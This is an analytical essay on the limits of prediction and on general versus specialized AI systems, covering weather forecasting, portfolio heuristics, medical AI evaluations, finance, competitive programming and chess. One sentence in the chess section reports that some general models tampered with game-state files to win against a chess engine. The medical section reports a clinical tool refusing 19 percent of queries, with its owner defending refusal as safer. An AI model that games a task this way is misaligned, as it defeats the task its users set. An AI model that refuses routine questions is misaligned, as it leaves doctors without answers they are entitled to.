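$$T = \tau \log_2 \frac{E}{\varepsilon}$$

| Improvement in starting measurements | Days gained if errors double daily | Days gained if errors double every 5 days |
|---|---|---|
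| 10 times more precise | 3.3 | 16.6 |
| 1,000 times more precise | 10.0 | 49.8 |
| 1,000,000 times more precise | 19.9 | 99.7 |

The atmosphere may be harder to predict than this formula implies. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that the smallest errors grow fastest, so a mistake about a gust of wind soon affects the forecast for a storm, and then for a whole weather system. Suppose halving the starting error extends the forecast by 5 days, and each further halving adds half as many days as the one before. Then even perfect measurements could not extend it by more than 10 days. Meteorologists call this kind of limit the butterfly effect in the strict sense.

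Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study, in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later simulations extended the limit only modestly, in some to 17 days outside the tropics and beyond 20 days within them.

Vonich and Hakim then looked for better starting conditions with GraphCast, an AI weather model. For two start times on each day of 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state to bring the forecast closer to the weather that had followed. Error after ten days fell by 86 percent on average, and all 732 forecasts improved. A smaller set, computed with greater numerical precision, remained useful for 27.5 days and showed some skill up to 33.

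A real forecaster can't adjust the starting conditions this way, because the method requires knowing the outcome. Adding the same average adjustment to each day's usual starting conditions reduced the error by only 1 to 2 percent. The tailored adjustments also made up for some of GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. They still think the atmosphere must be predictable on large scales for at least a month, because the forecasts followed the real weather for that long. If so, small-scale errors may have only a weak influence on large-scale weather.

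Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, give a reason to be cautious about this conclusion. Tiny errors usually grow much more slowly in AI weather models than in physics-based ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consist of snapshots taken hours apart with the small, fast motions missing. They tested this explanation on a simplified mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on all the details reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a network trained on coarse data. The second network had learned the average effect of the fast variables without tracking them.

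Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps is useful for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps is useful for only 2.0. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add its own errors, so this comparison is less clean than the one in the simplified system. Slow error growth in an AI model may reflect what its makers left out of its training data, so it is weak evidence about the atmosphere.

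The true limit is therefore still unsettled. Useful AI forecasts now reach about nine days ahead, so even if the traditional two-week limit is right, better methods and measurements could add several days.

The limit is harder to locate for sports, elections and wars. AI forecasters are now close to the best human ones, and Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) considers whether they will level off near the human level because the rest is unpredictable, or go far beyond it. Daniel Reeves argues that they will level off, citing a 2010 study he co-wrote on sports games and box-office receipts. In that study, prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 percent. Little else may have been predictable, but the bettors and the models may also have lacked the same information, such as an injury that a team had kept secret.

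### Simple rules and scarce data

A learner with little data has to balance two sources of error. Bias is the error that comes from wrong assumptions and remains however the sample turns out. Variance comes from reacting to the accidents of a particular sample. As Collins explains in *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off*, more complex models tend to have less bias but more variance. For an estimate of a fixed quantity:

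$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

In an invented example, three investors estimate a fund's long-run average return. The true average is 8 percent a year, and yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The first investor averages ten years of returns. This estimate has no bias, but its variance is $20^2/10 = 40$, so it is typically about 6 points off. The second ignores the data and always guesses 5 percent, which is 3 points off. The third relies mostly on that guess but gives the data some weight.

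| Estimate | Bias squared | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten years | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Always 5 percent | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 20 percent average, 80 percent guess | 5.8 | 1.6 | 7.4 |

An investor with ten years of returns from one fund does better to rely on a guess and ignore the data than to trust the data completely. This would remain true until the investor had about 44 years of returns. Combining the guess with the data works best, but to choose the proportions well, the investor has to know roughly how wrong the guess is likely to be, and can't learn that from those returns.

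In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz devised a method for dividing money among assets to get the best balance of return and risk. It requires each asset's expected return and a measure of how the assets move together, which investors estimate from past prices. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 methods of this kind with putting an equal share of the money into each asset. Across seven datasets, none was consistently better than equal shares on return relative to risk, the value of the return to a cautious investor, or the amount of trading required.

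An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), shows how badly a small estimation error can distort an optimized portfolio. Two assets both have a true expected return of 8 percent, and their prices move almost in step. The best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor estimates one return at 9 percent, the optimizer puts 635 percent of the money into that asset and −535 percent into the other. The investor would have to borrow the second asset and sell it to buy more of the first.

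DeMiguel and colleagues calculated how much data the basic optimizing method needs before it can be expected to beat equal shares. With figures typical of the US stock market, it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 assets and more than 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Investors typically use five or ten years. Optimizing should win when there are many years of data, few assets, and a best portfolio that is much better than equal shares.

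The result has held up fairly well. Gelmini (2024) repeated the study and found that changing the length of the data or the time between trades was not enough to beat equal shares systematically. But popular accounts overstate the result. Gigerenzer has told investors that the mathematics will pay off in about 500 years, and Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, finds the evidence behind this messier. The 500-year figure applies to 50 assets and the most basic method. One of the 14 methods tested, which minimizes risk and forbids selling borrowed assets, had the best return relative to risk, though its lead over equal shares was not statistically significant. Economists have since developed many more methods, which Yuan and Zhou list in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* before explaining how to beat equal shares.

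Gigerenzer and Brighton report similar results for other kinds of prediction. One of their 20 tests was to guess which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, from clues such as writing scores. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, calculates the best weight for each clue, while tallying counts the clues that point to each school. Regression fitted the known cases better, but tallying was more accurate on new ones. A rule called take-the-best, which checks the clues in order of reliability and decides on the first one that distinguishes the two schools, was more accurate still. It used 2.4 clues on average, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods.

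These rules don't work everywhere. Early research suggested that tallying succeeds when three conditions hold:

- The clues together account for no more than half of the variation in the outcome.
- There are no more than about ten known cases for each clue.
- The clues overlap, so that ignoring their exact weights does little harm.

Gigerenzer and Brighton present such findings as a challenge to the principle that people should use all free information, which they attribute to I. J. Good among others. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) answer this challenge convincingly in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They prove that tallying and take-the-best are equivalent to Bayesian learning with infinitely strong initial assumptions, while ordinary regression lies at the other extreme. Methods between the two performed better, just as the mixture did best in the investor's table.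 So Good's theorem still holds, and a learner with the right assumptions never does best by throwing information away.

But Good took for granted that the learner has the right assumptions. A more intelligent learner may be better at finding them, or at recognizing that ten years of prices are too few to trust. Once someone has discovered that dividing money equally among investments works well, though, anyone can copy the rule, and a brilliant investor with those ten years of prices may do only slightly better than someone who copies it.

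### When thinking is not the bottleneck

Economists ask what a business would gain from one more worker or machine. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains nothing from hiring another pilot. Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence, and uses "marginal returns to intelligence" to mean how much a task would benefit from more of it, and how soon. Besides the need for data and the unpredictability of chaotic systems, Amodei lists three factors that can limit what intelligence achieves. The outside world moves at its own speed, as when cells take days to grow. People impose constraints through laws, habits and institutions, and some physical laws cannot be broken.

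The effect on a project's speed is easy to calculate. If thinking takes up a share $f$ of the project's time, and becomes $s$ times faster while everything else stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50 percent | 1.82 | 2 |
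| 90 percent | 5.26 | 10 |

Suppose developing a new drug takes ten years, with two years of thinking and eight of experiments, trials and approval. Instant thinking would cut the total to eight years, making development only 1.25 times faster. Proving a theorem is almost entirely thinking and checking, so faster thinking can speed it up much more.

The formula counts only the thinking time that intelligence might save. Better thinking could also make half the experiments unnecessary. If that cut the eight years of experiments to four, and thinking took no time, the drug would arrive 2.5 times sooner. Better thinking could also pick more promising drugs. If two in ten succeeded instead of one in ten, each successful drug would require half as many trials, even if every trial took as long as before.

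Amodei argues that other factors heavily limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but that over time people can use intelligence to get around them, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments or a better system of clinical trials. He thinks a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could increase the rate of these discoveries tenfold. His evidence includes the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known about the natural bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it as a general tool. This suggests that ideas were in short supply. Still, the right idea looks easier to find in hindsight than it did among the thousands of other bacterial mechanisms that nobody has turned into a tool.

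The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the other factors to matter for much longer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and predict that its large economic and social effects will take decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and people and firms deciding to use those products. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden improvement in the methods won't necessarily change the economy suddenly.

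Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use medicine as an example in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Others answer that clinical trials take years, whoever designs the drugs, and consider the matter settled. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the second group about the bottleneck, but think it should go on to ask how to make drug testing faster, such as what prevents researchers from doing more of it by computer simulation and how regulators could change their procedures.

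They cite Amodei's essay as an example of the view that superintelligence will overcome such bottlenecks. This is a little unfair, since he lists the bottlenecks himself and rejects an instant transformation. Both sides agree that trials limit progress and that people can improve them, but they disagree about how fast change will come. Amodei expects radical change within five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

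A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks even Amodei concedes too much. For most of Amodei's bottlenecks, the participant sees no way to confidently rule out that far more intellectual work than civilization has ever put into any subject could speed them up or avoid them. This is a fair objection to calling a bottleneck permanent, but it doesn't show that a quick way around it exists.

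Finding a way around a bottleneck can also require waiting through it one more time. Suppose doctors want to know whether a drug prevents deaths over five years. A brilliant researcher might find a blood marker that, measured after a month, predicts those deaths, so that later trials could be far shorter. But to confirm that the marker works for this kind of drug, researchers may first have to follow patients for the full five years. Old records could save that time if past trials had stored suitable blood samples. Intelligence might therefore do little to shorten the first drug's trial, even if it greatly shortens later ones.

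### A data requirement that proved wrong

People can also misjudge where a bottleneck is. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would require about $10^{30}$ years of records, far longer than the age of the universe. Today's AI weather models learned from about 40 years of records and beat the best physics-based models on many common measures of accuracy, although they still predict unprecedented extremes poorly.

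The estimate assumed a method that searches the records for a day very like today and predicts that the same weather will follow. For example, if a good match had to agree on 30 independent quantities, each to within a tenth of its range, only about one day in $10^{30}$ would qualify. Neural networks don't need a match, because they learn how weather changes from one moment to the next and can apply this to conditions that have never occurred. They can also learn about one region from similar events in another. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that the coarse training data helped by removing the details in which errors grow fastest.

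The estimate may have been about right for someone searching for matching days, but it did not apply to forecasters with a better method. In the multiplication example, by contrast, no method can predict beyond the sixth digit, because the first six contain no information about the seventh.

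## General and specialized AI systems tested on the same work

Weather models are easy to compare because their forecasts can be checked against the actual weather. Most comparisons of general and specialized AI systems have no such test. People have to choose the questions, decide what makes an answer good and judge the answers, and the companies selling the systems have a lot of money at stake. The fiercest dispute has been in medicine. In June 2026, two groups of researchers compared the same medical tool with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available, and reached opposite conclusions.

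### Exam questions and hospital queries

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are AI tools that answer doctors' clinical questions. They search guidelines, journal articles and similar texts and base their answers on what they find, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) compared both tools with three frontier models.

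The researchers used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam, and 500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI built with physicians. They also used 100 queries that NYU clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT. Twelve physicians scored the answers to these queries from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written each answer. The first two columns of scores come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the third from the journal's *Peer Review File*.

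| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Hospital queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google's AI search summaries | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On the exam, Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500. Exams like this no longer distinguish between the best systems. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a newer OpenEvidence model, Darwin, got every MedQA question right.

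The hospital queries are better evidence. All twelve physicians ranked the three frontier models above the two clinical tools, although their scores for the same answer often differed by a point. They flagged harmful content and invented facts at rates that did not differ significantly between systems. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, averaging 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that it had trouble communicating rather than that it lacked knowledge.

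The first version of the study included neither those queries nor any human grading, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded all the HealthBench answers. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had built the test, supplied the grader and made one of the leading models being tested. Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the physicians' ratings and replacing the single grader with a panel of three AI models. But these were the same three frontier models being tested, so the reviewer still considered the grading circular and wanted the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence.

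The reviewer also pointed out that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the frontier models may have seen the questions in training. This can't explain the results on the hospital queries, which were never public. A stronger objection is that hidden instructions or length limits on the clinical tools' websites may have made their answers worse. The researchers typed every question into those websites by hand because the clinical tools, unlike the frontier models, offered them no API, a connection that lets programs send questions automatically.

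OpenEvidence called for a retraction. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, the company alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a rival product, and that the paper came after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed the relevant interests. NYU does develop its own medical AI, and the researchers suggested that hospitals build models from their own data to use alongside general ones. They therefore had something to gain from doubts about commercial clinical tools, but it is less obvious how they would gain from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic's models performing better.

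### OpenEvidence's own queries

Three days after the article appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). The results were out less than two weeks later. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence in a single week.

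For each question, a physician from the relevant specialty saw two answers without knowing where they came from, and said which was better on each of five criteria, or that they were about equal. A total of 149 physicians made 1,156 such comparisons. The main measure was the win difference:

$$\text{win difference} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

For example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45 percent of comparisons, less accurate in about 15 percent, and about equally accurate in the other 40 percent. The win difference is therefore 30 points. The table gives each system's average win difference against the other three.

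| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence also led on completeness, how easily a reader could verify the answer, and the quality of its sources, where its lead was largest at 38.8 points. These figures measure preference, and there was no answer key, so a 25-point lead on accuracy does not mean that OpenEvidence gave 25 percentage points more correct answers.

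Every system won more comparisons on accuracy than it lost when its answer was the longer of the two. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83 percent of its comparisons, so brevity may explain some of its poor result. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long. Familiarity doesn't fully explain that lead either, because physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred the tool, though by smaller margins.

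None of the researchers is affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only about one in eighty completed the survey, so those who took part may not be typical. As safeguards, the researchers agreed on the data collection with the company beforehand and fixed their analysis in advance, and the statistician worked without knowing which system was which. The questions, answers and ratings are also public.

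### Counting what the advice leaves out

A third study, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), examined how often AI advice could seriously harm a patient. Its 100 cases came from real messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked specialists for advice. Each case had 10 variants, which changed details that should not affect the advice. Panels of three physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, from 1 to 9. An action rated 9 would help so much that leaving it out could do severe harm, while an action rated 1 could do severe harm if a doctor carried it out. An AI grader matched each system's advice to the rated actions.

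The specialized tools did better on this test. In the July 2026 version, four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 5.4 percent of cases, compared with 8.9 to 24.6 percent for the general models. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases. More than four-fifths of the severe errors were omissions, though the grader often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it.

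Some of the clinical tools' advantage probably comes from their built-in instructions. When the researchers added a prompt asking for complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, presumably because the clinical tools already had such instructions. The clinical tools still did better as a group. General models also improved when one model reviewed another's advice, if the last reviewer was strong.

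Several of the researchers consult for Google, Google DeepMind or Meta, and the AI grader was a version of Google's Gemini. Any resulting bias would more likely have favored the general models, which lost. The selection of clinical tools is a bigger concern, because companies could refuse the researchers access. UpToDate's tool is missing from the comparison. The specialized tools' lead is also recent, since one of Nature Medicine's reviewers described the best one's margin in an earlier version of the study as very narrow.

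### Why the medical results conflict

| | NYU study | OpenEvidence queries | NOHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Exam, HealthBench, queries to a hospital's GPT | Queries to OpenEvidence, plus HealthBench | Doctors' messages to specialists |
| Who judged | Answer key, AI panel, 12 physicians | 149 physicians matched by specialty | AI grader using physicians' ratings |
| What they judged | Includes clarity | Includes sources and ease of checking | Potential harm |
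| Access to clinical tools | By hand, through websites | API | API |
| Which did better | General models | OpenEvidence | Clinical tools |

The questions differed because doctors use the two kinds of system differently. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's physicians tended to ask GPT short questions and OpenEvidence far longer ones. Adam Rodman, a physician who worked on NOHARM, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. A sample of queries to either system will therefore overrepresent the questions doctors already expect it to answer well.

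Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors prefer the general model's answer to 60 percent of short questions but only 30 percent of long ones, with no ties. If 80 percent of the questions are short, the general model wins 54 percent of comparisons. If 20 percent are short, it wins 36 percent. Two honestly conducted studies of the same systems can therefore produce different winners because they average over different mixes of tasks.

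The mix of questions can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ. Vishwanath's and Feng's teams both drew questions from HealthBench, although not the same sample. OpenEvidence trailed the frontier models by at least 14 points in Vishwanath's study, but in Feng's, physicians preferred its HealthBench answers on all five criteria, by 14 to 28 points.

AI graders don't always favor general models, so their use may not explain the NYU study's results. When Feng and colleagues had AI models repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. AI grading still has real problems, since GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers. The NYU panel graded answers against HealthBench's fixed lists of criteria, which may have favored different qualities than a direct choice between two answers would.

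Typing the questions by hand may have mattered more. When Wu and colleagues tested clinical products both ways, manual testing gave lower scores in every case they could compare. The manual tests were done somewhat earlier, so product updates may explain part of the difference. OpenEvidence also had time to improve between the two June studies, since the NYU team last used it in February 2026 and Feng and colleagues used the version available in mid-June.

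The choice of criteria can reverse a ranking even if everyone agrees about each answer. OpenEvidence's weakest point in the NYU study was clarity, and its greatest strength in the study by Feng and colleagues was the quality of its sources. Neither study assessed both. A specialist checking a treatment plan may care most about the sources, while a doctor between appointments may care more about clarity.

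Refusals raise the same problem. UpToDate's tool declined to answer 19 percent of queries, compared with 1 to 3 percent for OpenEvidence and the frontier models. Its owner's chief medical officer argued, as The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots* reports, that refusing a risky or incomplete question may be the safer choice. If the raters gave every refusal the lowest mark on all four criteria, the queries it did answer would have averaged:

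$$\frac{3.17 - 0.19 \times 1}{0.81} \approx 3.68$$

That would put it level with the frontier models on the questions it answered. The real effect was probably smaller, because a refusal can score well on safety. A doctor whose question it refused would still have to look elsewhere for an answer.

On balance, the evidence leans towards the clinical tools for detailed questions that need complete, well-sourced advice. NOHARM is the strongest support, because the study by Feng and colleagues depended so heavily on OpenEvidence. But the NYU physicians rated general models higher on short, everyday questions. None of these studies measured whether patients got better, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak there is too little evidence to claim that any of the systems improves patient outcomes.

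### Predictions from hospital records

Answering a doctor's question draws mostly on published knowledge. Predicting which patients will return to hospital within a month depends more on past patients' records, which are private and full of abbreviations and local conventions. Small specialized models have had an advantage with such records for years. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that clinical models with 345 million parameters did substantially better than much larger general models given only instructions and a few examples. The small models kept this advantage even when there were few labeled examples for fine-tuning (further training on the task itself).

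Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*. They trained a family of models called Lang1 on a mixture of web text and records from NYU Langone, then tested them on five prediction tasks, including readmission, death, length of stay and whether an insurer would refuse a claim. Without fine-tuning, both general and specialized models did poorly on most of these tasks. After fine-tuning, a Lang1 model with 1 billion parameters beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size, and general models without fine-tuning up to 671 times its size.

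The comparison with fine-tuned general models is more informative because both sides had learned from examples of the task, so Lang1's remaining advantage probably came from its earlier training on hospital notes. The researchers tested their own hospital's model on that hospital's records, where it should do best, although they report that it also carried over to another health system.

Oermann was a senior author of both this paper and the Nature Medicine article. The two results are compatible. A frontier model can have more medical knowledge than a clinical tool and still be worse at predicting which of one hospital's patients will be readmitted, because the relevant patterns were never in its training data.

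### Finance

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. About half its training text was financial, much of it from the company's archives. It beat general models of similar size on financial tests. Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no special financial training, did better on most of the tasks where the two could be compared. On questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got 76 percent right and BloombergGPT 43 percent.

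BloombergGPT stayed slightly ahead of GPT-4 at picking out the names of people, places and organizations in financial documents, scoring 61 to GPT-4's 57. An older and far smaller statistical model, trained on examples of that one task, scored 83. BloombergGPT lost to a stronger general model on work that, unlike this task, needed reasoning.

A more recent specialized model has done better. In June 2026 the investment firm Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines reported that their fine-tuned model answered correctly 84.7 percent of the time, compared with 78.2 percent for a frontier model, which amounts to about 30 percent fewer errors. The fine-tuned model also cost 13.8 times less to run. Both companies benefit from the result, since Thinking Machines sells a service for fine-tuning models and Bridgewater can advertise its expertise.

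"Correct" here means matching labels that record the private judgment of Bridgewater's experts. A general model can't have learned how a firm would classify a document if the firm has never published its reasoning. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model one firm's judgment cheaply, but it doesn't show that the judgment is right about markets.

BloombergGPT's training data also included private data, but the tests on which GPT-4 scored higher depended mainly on reading, arithmetic and general knowledge. Private data gives a specialized model a lasting advantage only if the task requires information from that data.

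### Programming and mathematics

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a nearly controlled test of specialization, in which OpenAI compared its own systems. OpenAI had adapted its general model o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The adapted version, o1-ioi, had extra training on programming and followed a procedure designed by hand. For each part of a problem, it wrote 10,000 programs, ran them on test inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and used a scoring system to choose which to submit. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, around the middle of the human contestants.

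OpenAI's next general model, o3, scored 395 on the same problems under the same limit, enough for a gold medal, without a procedure designed for the contest. It still generated about a thousand programs per problem, but it had learned to do some of the checking itself. For example, it wrote a slow, simple solution and compared its output with that of a faster one.

Because o3 was newer and had received far more training, this was not a fair comparison of the two approaches. OpenAI also didn't report what a hand-tailored version of o3 would have scored. The result shows that a better general model can overtake an older tailored one, but not that tailoring had become useless.

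In mathematics, too, a general model overtook specialized systems. In 2024 Google DeepMind used two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. A year later, a version of the company's general model Gemini read the new problems in English and scored 35, enough for a gold medal, within the contest's time limit. Google had given it a collection of worked solutions and some advice on olympiad problems, so it was not a pure generalist.

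In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI. This was not a direct comparison, since no specialized system was competing, but it shows that an AI doesn't have to be built for mathematics to help with mathematics of this kind.

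A specialized program was still essential to confirming the result. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and no person could have checked that much by reading. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checking program doesn't need any information about prime numbers, and mathematicians trust it largely because it does little more than apply fixed rules.

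### Protein folding and chess

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of those molecules, after training on structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. A person could reason through very little of that information in words, so people have mostly used general language models alongside such systems rather than in place of them.

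In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), researchers at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub had several copies of a general model take the roles of scientists and plan a project to design nanobodies, small proteins that can attach to a virus. The general model chose the approach and the tools, which included AlphaFold and a language model trained only on proteins. Two of the 92 resulting nanobodies looked promising against recent variants of the coronavirus. The general model did the planning, which AlphaFold could not have done, but it relied on AlphaFold to predict the proteins' shapes.

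In chess, general models without tools were still far weaker than specialized programs in 2025. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for general models held that August by Google's Kaggle platform, beating xAI's Grok 4 in all four games of the final. Magnus Carlsen, commenting on the match, put o3 at about the level of a club player rated 1,200. Carlsen is rated above 2,800 and loses to free chess programs such as Stockfish. General models have improved a lot since then, but even a large improvement would leave them well short of Stockfish.

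Transformers can play chess well when trained for it, so the type of network does not explain why frontier models are weak at the game. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained a transformer only on chess positions, taken from 10 million games and evaluated by Stockfish. With 270 million parameters and no search through possible moves, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. A frontier model has many times as much capacity, but its developers have little reason to devote much of its training to chess.

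A general model can play chess as well as Stockfish by running it and copying its moves, so the result of a contest between them depends on whether the rules allow this. If a user only wants good moves, adding the general model uses more electricity without improving them. It becomes useful when the user wants an explanation of a mistake or a training plan based on fifty lost games.

The extra ability can also cause trouble. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025) reported that some general models, told to win against a strong chess engine, tampered with the files that recorded the position, which a chess engine has no way of doing.

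### Specialists built from general models

Stockfish and AlphaFold can do almost nothing outside their own fields. Most of the other specialists in these comparisons are general models with something added. OpenAI made o1-ioi from o1, and Bridgewater's model also began as a general one. Lang1 was trained from scratch, but on far more web text than hospital records. The designs of OpenEvidence and UpToDate are secret, though both are based on language models. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) reports that, in the company's own survey, physicians described the preferred answer as nearly the same or only a bit better in 67 percent of comparisons. Doximity attributes this to the tools' reliance on similar underlying models.

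A win by such a specialized system is not evidence against general intelligence, because the system has the general model's language and knowledge as well as whatever its makers added. Feng and colleagues likewise think their result shows how much targeted engineering can add, not that general models cannot answer clinical questions.

A specialized system's loss to a general one is no evidence against specialization either, because the specialized system may be built on an older model. One of Nature Medicine's reviewers made a similar point, that such tests partly measure how new each system is, which favors companies that update their models often. OpenAI's results on the programming site Codeforces show the effects of both tailoring a model and replacing it with a newer one. Tailoring o1 raised its rating from 1,673 to 2,214, a gain of 541 points. The next general model, o3, reached 2,724,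 which was 1,051 points above o1 and nearly twice the gain from tailoring.

Developers can respond by tailoring the new model too. How long their advantage lasts depends on what they add. A hand-designed procedure for testing programs lost its value once a general model had learned to test its own programs. The advantage from Bridgewater's labels and NYU's patient records should last longer, because a new general model won't be trained on them unless their owners share them.

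## One general system or many specialized ones

A hospital can test two AI systems on its own records and keep the better one. Such a test doesn't show whether anyone needs a general system, because a large enough collection of specialized systems might cover everything people want done. Suppose separate narrow systems, each limited to its own task, supplied every ability people hope to get from general AI, from proving theorems to running a warehouse. If people would lose nothing, generality is just one way of supplying those abilities. But they might lose help with new tasks, the ability to combine knowledge from different fields, or a saving in total cost.

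### What a collection of narrow systems would lack

A list of the abilities people want covers only the tasks they know about today. When a new disease or a new kind of fraud appears, human engineers or an AI that builds specialized systems would have to supply another one, so a collection of specialized systems depends on general intelligence from outside. If the collection included a system that could build new ones in every field, that system would itself be a generalist.

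Adaptation is possible without a general learner, though it is wasteful. Bacteria become resistant to new antibiotics although no bacterium learns to resist them. A few happen to carry a useful mutation, most of the others die, and the survivors multiply. A company could adapt similarly by trying thousands of random variants of its narrow systems on each new task. This works if trials are cheap and failures do little harm, which is rarely true of medical treatments or bridges.

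Combining knowledge can matter even when every specialist does its own job perfectly. In an invented example, 1 in 100 patients with a certain complaint has lead poisoning. One system examines skin, another reads blood tests and a third tracks pollution. Each finds a sign that is three times as common among patients with lead poisoning as among the others. A single sign raises the probability from 1 percent to about 3 percent, so if each system raises an alarm only at 10 percent, none of them will. If the signs are independent, all three together raise the probability to about 21 percent.

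A pocket calculator could do the multiplication, but something first has to recognize that these three systems have evidence about the same question. Engineers can build that connection in advance for lead, because doctors already know the signs. They can't build one for every combination, since 100 systems form 161,700 groups of three. A coordinator would need to know something about every field to find the useful groups.

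A user who was certain never to need a new ability or an unforeseen combination of abilities could manage without generality. That user would choose between one general system and many specialized ones on price and quality alone.

### When a specialist pays for itself

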